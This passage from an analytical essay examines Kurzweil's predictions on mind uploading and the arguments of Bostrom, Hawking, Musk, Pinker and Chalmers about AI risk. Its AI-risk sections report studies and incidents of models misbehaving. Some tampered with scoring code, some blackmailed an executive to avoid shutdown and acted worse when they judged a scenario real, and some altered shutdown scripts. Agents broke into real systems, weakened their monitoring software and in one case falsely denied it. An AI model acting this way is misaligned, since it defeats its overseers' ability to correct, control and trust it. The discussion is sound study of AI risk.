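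Measuring activity in a living brain could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80% in young zebrafish and half in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. Kurzweil's nanorobots are supposed to avoid those limits by measuring from inside the brain, but nobody has built one.

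It is also unclear how much of a person the structure contains. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they disagreed on which physical details matter. They gave a median estimate of about 40% for the chance that someone could extract any long-term memory from a snapshot of a brain's structure. One author works for a foundation that preserves bodies in the hope of reviving them, so the survey is unlikely to be biased towards scepticism. Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* describes a direct test, a $100,000 prize for reading a single non-trivial memory from a wiring map, which was still on offer in 2025.

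### Running it

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Uploading requires an emulation, because a simulation might match the brain only on the outputs that someone has checked.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder reported the announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more modest, a model of about 140,000 neurons connected to a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. When the virtual legs touch sugar, taste neurons become active, the activity spreads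 through the mapped connections, and neurons that control feeding respond.

The result is impressive because the designers did not write the feeding response into the brain model. An earlier study had given every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection from the wiring map, multiplied by a single number for the whole brain. The wiring alone was enough to produce feeding in response to sugar. But Eon trained the walking movements separately to imitate real flies, and the brain model only steers them, through a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands to a fly's body. The simulated fly's vision has almost no effect on its behavior, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

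When the male connectome came out that September, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at how they worked, found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement, and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." One hobbyist, whose fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was trained on a single track and couldn't play others.

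Flies are also easier to model than people. Mineault notes that their wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and determines much of their behaviour, whereas the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. A model of a typical fly can therefore work quite well, but a model of a typical human would not preserve anyone, because an upload has to capture what differs between one person and another.

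Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns supports this forecast less than it supports forecasts about AI. Computers have already run networks close to the size of the human brain, although with very simple neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues say in their summary that the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years, but notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if the plan succeeds, a model that learns to predict brain activity may be only a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

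The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey gave median dates of about 2045 for an emulation of the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Their date for a human is some eighty years later than Kurzweil's. They answered before AI's biggest recent advances in research, so their dates may well be too late. But for Kurzweil to be right, scientists would have to go from an incomplete emulation of a worm to a complete emulation of a human in about fifteen years.

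### Would the copy be conscious?

The philosopher John Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, is about whether running a program could ever be enough for a mind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes of the characters and passes out the characters the rules specify. To the people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough for understanding.

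Searle used the argument against Kurzweil in a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The usual answer is the systems reply, which concedes that the man doesn't understand Chinese but says the whole system does, including the rules and the notes he makes. He is only one part of it, as a neuron is one part of a brain. This is a functionalist answer, since functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of, just as a mousetrap is whatever catches mice.

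Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. A functionalist can answer that the man's brain would now support two minds, and that asking the English-speaking one tells us nothing about the other. This answer sounds strange, but the case is strange too. If the program needs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps a second, Kurzweil's estimate for a brain, a man doing one step a second would need about 630 million years to get through one second of conversation. We have no reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand.

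Kurzweil replied, in extracts that Angelica (2001) posted to a mailing list, that by Searle's reasoning a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese either, because no neuron understands Chinese and neurons only respond to chemicals and voltages. Searle agreed that brains are machines and that they think, but he attributed this to their biology, and he pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. In his original 1980 paper he even considered a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, which is exactly what uploading would require. He replaced the neurons with water pipes and asked where the understanding was in that system.

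Both sides are appealing to intuition at this point. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point in a 1999 letter about Searle's review, describing a chasm between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and those of the newer sciences of mind. It also helps the functionalist that a simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. Searle needed to show that understanding is more like wetness than addition, which the Chinese room doesn't do.

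David Chalmers offered a more careful argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did, until your brain is entirely artificial. Your behaviour never changes. If you are no longer conscious at the end, your consciousness either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded along the way. It is hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end consciousness. If it faded, then halfway through you would have had only dim experiences while sincerely insisting that they were as vivid as ever. You would have been thinking clearly yet completely wrong about your own mind, which is also hard to believe. Chalmers concluded that your consciousness would most probably stay the same throughout.

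People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. The damage explains their mistake, but in Chalmers's case every part of the brain still works normally. Searle imagined the patient noticing with horror that his experience was shrinking while his mouth went on saying that all was well. To notice this, the patient would need a new thought, which the chips rule out unless thoughts can change without any change in what the brain does.

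I take it that the weakest point is elsewhere, in what the chips have to copy.

 

If some of a neuron's effects depend on its living chemistry, a chip that copied them all might have to be very like a neuron. Some theories of consciousness are also incompatible with functionalism. According to the integrated information theory of the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost none. Chalmers's argument makes it more plausible that an upload would be conscious, but no experiment can yet decide between these views, because the upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

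### Would it be the same person?

Suppose a scanner copies your brain without harming it, and the copy wakes up in a computer, fully conscious, with all your memories up to the scan. You then go home. The copy is plainly someone else, because you can have a headache when it doesn't. If a technician offered to kill you painlessly, on the grounds that the copy would carry on, you would have good reason to refuse. Kurzweil admits that he would refuse too.

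That is a problem for his view that he is his pattern, because the copy has the same pattern and so should be him. It is also a problem for Nectome's customers. If the copy is someone else when the original survives, it is hard to see how killing the original could make the copy the same person.

Gradual replacement suggests instead that a person could survive being copied into a computer. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month. The person does not seem to die in any one month, and after 100 months the whole brain is artificial. If they survive that, they should also survive the same replacement in 100 minutes or 100 seconds, and a fast enough replacement is hardly different from destroying the brain and starting a copy. Kurzweil prefers gradual replacement, and thinks people will already be mostly non-biological by the time sudden copying is available.

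Small steps can be misleading, however. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Gradual replacement also runs into a problem if the surgeons keep the old neurons and reassemble them. The rebuilt brain would then wake up with a strong claim to be the original, and the gradual replacement would have amounted to copying.

The main theories of personal identity give different answers:

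| What makes someone the same person | Copy made, original survives | Scan destroys the original | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern | both are you | you survive | you survive |
| Continuous memory and character, with no rival | the copy is not you | you survive | you survive |
| The same brain | the copy is not you | you die | you may survive if it is slow |
| The same living animal | the copy is not you | you die | you don't survive outside the body |
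| The same soul | nobody can tell by looking | nobody can tell | nobody can tell |

In the first case, the pattern theory implies that two people are both you and therefore each other, which is absurd. The theory of continuous memory avoids this by holding that you survive only if no one else has a rival claim to be you, but then your survival can depend on whether a technician in another room switched off a machine. Theories based on the brain or the animal avoid both problems, but have difficulty explaining why the material should matter so much if everything you remember and care about continues without it.

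The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to care about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters is that someone in the future has your memories, intentions and character, connected to yours in the right way. A copy would then be about as good as ordinary survival, even if it wasn't you. Few people find this easy to believe when they imagine being the original who is left behind. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, while 27% thought the person would survive.

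### Chatbots of the dead

Software that imitates dead people is already on sale. Microsoft had just patented a way to turn a person's records into a chatbot when UC Riverside (2021) asked its academics about the idea. Language models have since made such imitations inexpensive and much more convincing than Fredbot.

A language model that imitates a person is not an upload, and improving the model won't make it one. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, so the diary doesn't show which one did.

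Kurzweil's other sources can't supply the missing information. DNA contains no memories, and identical twins share the same DNA but are different people. Kurzweil remembers Fredric only as a son saw him. Even if the finished avatar convinces Kurzweil, he can check it only against what he already knows, and most of that will have gone into building it. Anything that Fredric never wrote down or told anyone was probably lost in 1970, when his brain decayed.

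Even the theories of identity most favorable to uploading give little support to Kurzweil's plan to recreate his father, Fredric, as an avatar. They require Fredric's memories and character to continue, and the avatar would have only a reconstruction of what other people noticed about him. Kurzweil may still get the program he described to Michigan Public, one that "seemed like talking to him", and it could comfort him in his grief, but Fredric would not be there to benefit from it.

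## The warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

Between August 2014 and January 2015, several famous people warned publicly that AI might one day destroy humanity. Like Kurzweil, they expected machines to overtake people, but they did not share his confidence that the result would be good. Most gave no date for a disaster. They said that a certain kind of AI could be extremely dangerous if someone built it, and such a conditional forecast is harder to check than Kurzweil's. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed case for the warnings in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

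### What they said

In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about a new version of the system he used to talk, which contained some basic AI. He answered, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He expected full AI to redesign itself ever faster, as in Good's intelligence explosion, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included the less gloomy view of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and was betting on a good outcome, but he said that nobody could know whether it would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us.

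Musk's warnings had begun in August, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that, answering a question at MIT that October, he guessed that AI was "probably" our biggest existential threat, compared developing it to summoning a demon, and suggested national or international oversight. A comment he posted on the website Edge in November disappeared within minutes, but Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserves the text. In it, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He said he didn't mean narrow AI, which does only one kind of task.

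In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reports his reply. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought should be good if people managed it well. He expected machines to be intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades after that, and he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

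The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that works on existential risks, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder than its reputation and never mentions extinction. It says that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, but also Walsh, who doubted that there would be runaway growth in machine intelligence.

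| Speaker | What had a date | What was conditional or hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | nothing | AI is probably the biggest existential threat |
| Musk, November 2014 | a risk of something seriously dangerous within five to ten years | nothing |
| Hawking, December 2014 | nothing | full AI could end the human race |
| Open letter, January 2015 | nothing | research could help to avoid pitfalls |
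| Gates, January 2015 | concern a few decades after machines take many jobs | the job losses should be positive if managed well |
| Hawking, May 2015 | computers overtake humans within 100 years | when they do, their goals must match ours |

### How warnings turned into predictions

Hawking made the last remark in the table at a conference in London. The date he gave was only for when computers would overtake people, and he mentioned their goals as something to get right by then. Ubergizmo's headline, *Stephen Hawking Predicts Robot Apocalypse Within 100 Years* (2015), attached the date to the danger and left out the condition about goals. The article said Hawking had predicted that robots would become sentient and try to destroy the human race, but he mentioned neither robots, sentience nor an attack in the two sentences it quoted.

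The Week treated Gates similarly. He had described a concern for some decades in the future, but the headline of its article *Bill Gates* said that artificial intelligence "is a threat to humans". The article contrasted Gates with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who did not believe that AI presented any great risks, although he had signed the open letter that many readers took as a prediction of doom.

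Sceptical scholars made the same kind of mistake. Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books in October 2014 and wrote that it warned of an "impending apocalypse" in which intelligent computers would arrive "soon". Bostrom had said nearly the opposite about timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his view that experts gave too little weight to late dates. He thought a 10% chance of human-level AI not existing by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. Some headlines exaggerated in the other direction. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers, robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015) relied partly on the claim that machines lacked the creativity and common sense to replace people in many jobs, which is weak evidence about later machines that have both.

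Unlike the other warnings, Musk's November comment gave dates. The five years ended in 2019 and the ten in 2024, and no general AI had caused a disaster by either date. But he had forecast a *risk*, which can exist without anything happening, so he was not clearly wrong. This also made the forecast much less useful to anyone who wanted to prepare for a particular event.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argued that superintelligence is possible, that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. He also argued that a fast rise in intelligence could make one such machine more powerful than everyone else combined. If all this is true, humanity's future would depend on that machine's goals. The argument for catastrophe also requires that the machine's makers fail to give it safe goals.

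Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. While the machine is weak, it improves the production line and pleases its owners. It becomes dangerous when it is much better than they are at planning, science and persuasion.

### Whether superintelligence is possible, and worth discussing yet

The human brain shows that a physical object can be generally intelligent, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that evolution had reached the highest possible intelligence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. A computer can also be much bigger than a brain, and its owners can copy a working program as often as they like.

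The psychologist Steven Pinker called AGI a barely coherent concept. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to its own kind of problem, and argued that a system therefore has to learn about the world one domain at a time. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI, although DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly trying to.

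Recent language models also count against Pinker's account of learning. The same model can now write software, discuss a medical case and prove a theorem, although nobody built a separate module for each. He was right that abilities are uneven, and there is still no single point at which a machine becomes "human-level", but a machine can be dangerous without beating people at everything.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, objected that the warnings were premature. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might have that problem one day, he argued, but nobody had landed on the planet yet, so nobody could do useful work on it.

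MIRI replied that the date of AGI's arrival doesn't by itself determine when safety research should start. If AGI were 200 years away but safe AGI took 250 years to develop, people would have no time to spare. Security research usually follows new technology, because engineers rarely protect something until they know that it works. Not knowing the date is also no reason to assume a late one. In 1850 a well-informed person could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes would arrive within sixty years, but could not reasonably have been confident that they were centuries away.

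Ng's claim about distance now looks wrong, because AI companies already study how their systems might escape control, while nobody has landed on Mars. His claim about wasted effort has held up somewhat better, since much of the early theory concerned idealised agents that have little in common with today's language models. But some early work was very useful. Paul Christiano had signed the open letter as a graduate student. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. They were motivated partly by safety, and the method later helped make ChatGPT possible.

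The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, called the fear of superintelligence a distraction. In a 2016 essay he accepted that true AI was logically possible but considered it utterly implausible. He thought worrying about it was a luxury for people in rich countries, who risked neglecting the real harms that humans do with technology. His charge depends heavily on true AI being implausible, because a real danger would have to be weighed against other problems rather than dismissed as a distraction.

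In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain that tested whether warnings of existential risk distract from immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against distraction among the public, but it doesn't show how governments divide their time or donors their money, which is the more serious version of Floridi's complaint.

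### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

Bostrom's second premise, which he called the orthogonality thesis, was that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The paperclip machine might understand that people value music, children and justice, but this knowledge would not give it a reason to protect them.

Searle thought that machines could have no goals at all. He extended the Chinese room argument from understanding to motives. To worry about a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, we must suppose that its malice is real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He allowed that someone could program robots to kill, but denied that computers could set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires.

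AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, as saying in 2014 that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions." A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on whatever objective the system has, and a system can search for such decisions without feeling anything.

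In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants Searle the Chinese room for the sake of argument and shows that it doesn't rule out dangerous AI. He describes a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to value having both rooks on a certain file, and then manoeuvre to get them there, although no programmer told it to. Searle could insist that the program has no real desire to move its rooks, but it still beats its opponent.

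AI agents now pursue goals through long series of steps that nobody specified, so Searle's objection now gives almost no reason to think AI is safe. It is still relevant to whether a machine could suffer or deserve blame.

Pinker accepted that goals and intelligence are independent. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, which is very close to Bostrom's premise. But he argued that the paperclip story refutes itself, because a machine intelligent enough to turn the universe into paperclips would also be intelligent enough to understand the order. Working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting aims, he said, are part of intelligence.

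This objection seems to have defeated one version of the story. Today's models usually understand a vague request much as a person would, and they rarely behave like the genie who grants a wish too literally. But Bostrom's machine knows what its owners meant and has a different goal. Researchers found something like this on a small scale in 2025, when models cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored their work. When asked afterwards, some of them correctly answered that the user would not have wanted this, so understanding the user's wishes had not been enough to prevent the cheating.

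### Whether most goals favour survival and resources

The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make a billion paperclips a year, but its owners plan to switch it off tonight. If it allows the shutdown, it will make none. A plan to prevent the shutdown with even a 10% chance of success is therefore worth an expected 100 million paperclips a year, so the machine would prefer the plan even without a fear of death. The same calculation applies to almost any goal the machine could pursue better by staying on, such as curing a disease or winning at chess.

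The same applies to resources. Russell noted that a system which optimises some variables will often push the ones it ignores to extreme values. If the paperclip factory shared 100 megawatts of electricity with a town, and the machine's objective included paperclips but not the town, the machine would meet its objective best by leaving the town with no power, rather than slightly less than usual.

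A modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom considered a machine told to make only a million paperclips. After finishing, it could keep using more resources to recount them, because there would always be a small chance of a mistake. This problem seems avoidable, for instance by limiting how hard the machine tries, but engineers would have to anticipate every such problem or notice it in time.

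In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker argued that people who expect machines to seize power were projecting their own "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto them. That psychology evolved in one species of primate, and a designed machine need not share it. He joked that these forecasters never imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

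That criticism is fair to films and to journalists who illustrated their articles with the Terminator, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, which has no wish to dominate anyone. In October 2015, in answers collected in World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), Hawking himself said the risk was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. Eden found that nearly all the serious literature rejected the idea of malevolent machines and focused on the danger of indifferent ones, yet critics kept attributing film plots to it.

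Pinker had a better argument about safeguards. Engineers build them into table saws and cars without new moral philosophy, and he expected AI to improve slowly enough for people to test it at every stage. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. But Russell meant that AI research should treat safety the same way, while Pinker took the remark as a reason to be confident that it would.

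Testing a machine that can plan also differs from testing a bridge. Bostrom warned that a weak system with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to act without permission. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies access to the email of a fictional company. The models found messages showing that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. One of Anthropic's own models made the threat much more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than Pinker assumed.

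The non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models altered the shutdown program. Other researchers suspected that the models had treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the assignment, and found that clearer instructions removed most or all of this behaviour. That is reassuring about current models, which can evidently follow such instructions, but the original behaviour matches Bostrom and Russell's description of a system that avoids shutdown in order to finish its assignment.

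In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google reported that their models had entered real organisations' computers during security tests, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-data portal. Anthropic concluded that its models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide this. OpenAI also described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them. One then falsely denied doing so, and the company had no satisfying explanation.

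None of these models showed hatred or a desire to rule. Their conduct looks much more like indifference in pursuit of an assigned task, which supports Bostrom and Russell against Pinker's claim that the fears are mere projection. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the paperclip story, in which a machine pursues one fixed goal in every situation for years. Today's models acquire many overlapping tendencies from human writing and from training, and the wording of a request can affect which one they follow. Nobody knows whether further training will make their aims more consistent, or whether the result would be kind or dangerous. "Most goals" in Bostrom's argument also means most of the possible goals for a machine, and developers do not choose among those at random.

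### Whether one system could gain decisive power

Bostrom needed a fourth premise, because a disobedient paperclip machine would be only a nuisance if its owners could still unplug it. The premise was that a system might improve so fast that nobody had time to respond or build a rival. He called the result a decisive strategic advantage. People dispute whether a system could improve that fast. Separately, some critics doubted that even a very intelligent machine could turn intelligence into power.

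In a 2015 talk, Bostrom compared our position relative to AI with that of Neanderthals, who died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and gorillas, which nearly did (CIO, *Future of Humanity*, 2015). The comparison shows that intelligence can matter more than strength. But people would design an AI, inspect it at every stage and control its electricity supply, at least at the beginning. Gorillas had no comparable advantages over humans.

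Pinker argued that an AGI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Lanier made a more practical version of the point in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. If someone works out how to print cheap drones that kill people, he argued, it makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sends them. He thought the danger lay in the drones, and that talk of AI let the technology industry avoid the uncomfortable political question of how to control such devices.

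Controlling dangerous devices remains good advice, since it would help against both human and artificial attackers, but it works best when someone can list the devices in advance. A capable AI could look for a device that people forgot to list, or pay or persuade someone to act for it. The comparison to a brain in a vat is also outdated, because companies and their customers have connected AI agents to email, the internet and corporate software to make them useful. The break-ins of 2026 show that software can do real harm with that access alone.

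The intrusions don't show decisive power, since people found and stopped them and the damage was limited. Several companies have also stayed within months of one another, which so far counts against Bostrom's picture of a single system pulling far ahead of every rival. A world with many strong systems might be safer if they check one another, but companies train them in similar ways, so they could share the same faults, in which case it might be no safer.

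### Researchers who joined the warnings

In the 2010s, sceptics could fairly say that the loudest warnings came from people outside AI research. Russell was a prominent exception. Pinker wrote in 2018 that most AI experts were not very worried about the danger.

This changed publicly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Gates, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had started the neural-network revival with the help of his students. Hinton had also signed the 2015 letter, but it committed him to very little. The new statement explicitly mentioned extinction, though it gave no date or probability.

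Hinton left Google that same month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had previously expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer did. He explained that thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then share it exactly by combining their connection strengths, which human brains cannot do. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought that optimists and pessimists differ more in temperament than in technical judgement, and that his own worry had something to do with being "mildly depressed".

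António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, overstated even the 2023 statement when he said that scientists had declared AI a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had listed both as priorities but had not said that the risks were equal. Fisher and Severini add that he treated the statement as the settled view of experts, who were deeply divided. Yann LeCun, for example, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a signatory in 2015, continued to dismiss fears of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen suspected that some of the company bosses who signed wanted rules that would keep out competitors. That might explain their signatures, but not Hinton's, since he had just quit his job.

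Christiano gave the most urgent recent warning. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Like Musk in 2014, he put a date on a risk, so he would not strictly be proved wrong if 2029 passed without a takeover. But he also named a cause that researchers can look for now. Companies train models by rewarding high scores, and he fears that the models are learning to fool whoever does the scoring. If he is right, the kind of cheating researchers found in 2025 should become harder to detect as models improve, unless companies change how they train them.

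## The dispute over runaway machine intelligence

Bostrom's fear that one machine could outgrow all its rivals depends on Good's intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. Markoff (2016) reported in *The New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted that idea. Among the critics, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought human-level AI was far away. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but disputed that its improvement would run away.

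### Does AI need a theory of the mind?

Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming" (Allen and Greaves, 2011).

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. The first is that fast computers are no use without software. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045. Their main reason was the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to go further, so their theories grow more complicated and progress slows.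 Duplicating a brain doesn't avoid this, because a scan is useless to anyone who doesn't know how the parts behave. Building from scratch seemed no easier, since the AI of 2011 was so narrow. A chess program couldn't use its skill in other games, and a medical program full of facts about the body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen didn't seem to have read his 2005 book. To show how fast software can improve, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute by 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also cited IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had got its knowledge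 by reading 200 million pages of text. He argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the whole human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes.

The planning problem was a favourable example because it came from a field where success is easy to measure. The genome argument is also weaker than it looks. The instructions for growing a brain are short, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also needs years of experience before it can do much.

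Building AI from scratch turned out to work. Neural networks learn grammar, medicine and programming from examples, so slow progress in human theories of intelligence hardly holds them back. A single language model can now play many games, and it would easily infer that a tightrope walker has good balance.

Allen and Greaves were right that understanding intelligence would be slow work. Neuroscientists can't yet predict a worm's behaviour from its wiring, and AI researchers can't fully explain how their own models reach an answer. But Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it. Within days of their article, the writer Lincoln Cannon pointed out in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can model systems they don't understand, though he expected brain scans to make this possible.

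The claim about 2045 has nineteen years left to come true, but most of the argument for it no longer holds. The argument had a gap even in 2011. As AI Impacts points out, we can't tell from slow progress alone whether a field will reach a particular goal by a particular year. We also need to measure how much progress the goal still requires.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers gave the intelligence explosion its most careful form in the 2010 paper that also imagined replacing neurons with chips. He called human-level machine intelligence AI, anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+, and anything as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse AI++. He then argued:

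1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his forecast was far more cautious than Kurzweil's. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to create them.

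Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so another machine could in principle imitate it. He also argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Few people who have used the AI of 2026 would reject this premise, although they might disagree about whether it has already come true.

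The second premise depends on how people create the AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get a child far cleverer than any human. Copying a brain might have the same limitation. Chalmers thought that most other methods would be extendible, meaning that people who used them to reach human level could soon improve them to surpass it. Machine learning has been very extendible so far. For years, developers improved language models by training them in much the same way with more data and computing power, and later they added new kinds of training.

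The third premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers needed each generation of AI to improve on the last by at least the same proportion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. He based this premise on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admitted that the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case all the generations together would add only about 21%.

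Chalmers supported the thesis by observing that small differences between people can have large effects. The difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small compared with that between a person and a mouse, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This example is only moderately persuasive, since Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. The premise also requires generations to be short, since 49 generations of ten years each would take almost five centuries.

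Chalmers thought human choices were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a small example of such a choice. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its strongest type of model after signs that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on such models fell by 59%. Training of other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, which shows that a company can hold back one model without slowing its research very much.

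### Walsh's objections

Walsh thought Chalmers had confused being able to do a task with being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had become very good at recognising speech and pictures, but this had not improved the methods for training them, which people still had to work out. Walsh compared the networks to humans, who find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning in general.

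He was right about the AI of his day, but his distinction matters less than he thought. AI research is itself a task, and a system that can do it can write code and plan experiments for its successor, as an employee would, without needing to look inside itself. AI agents at the leading companies now do some of this work every day, so this objection is more clearly outdated than any of the others.

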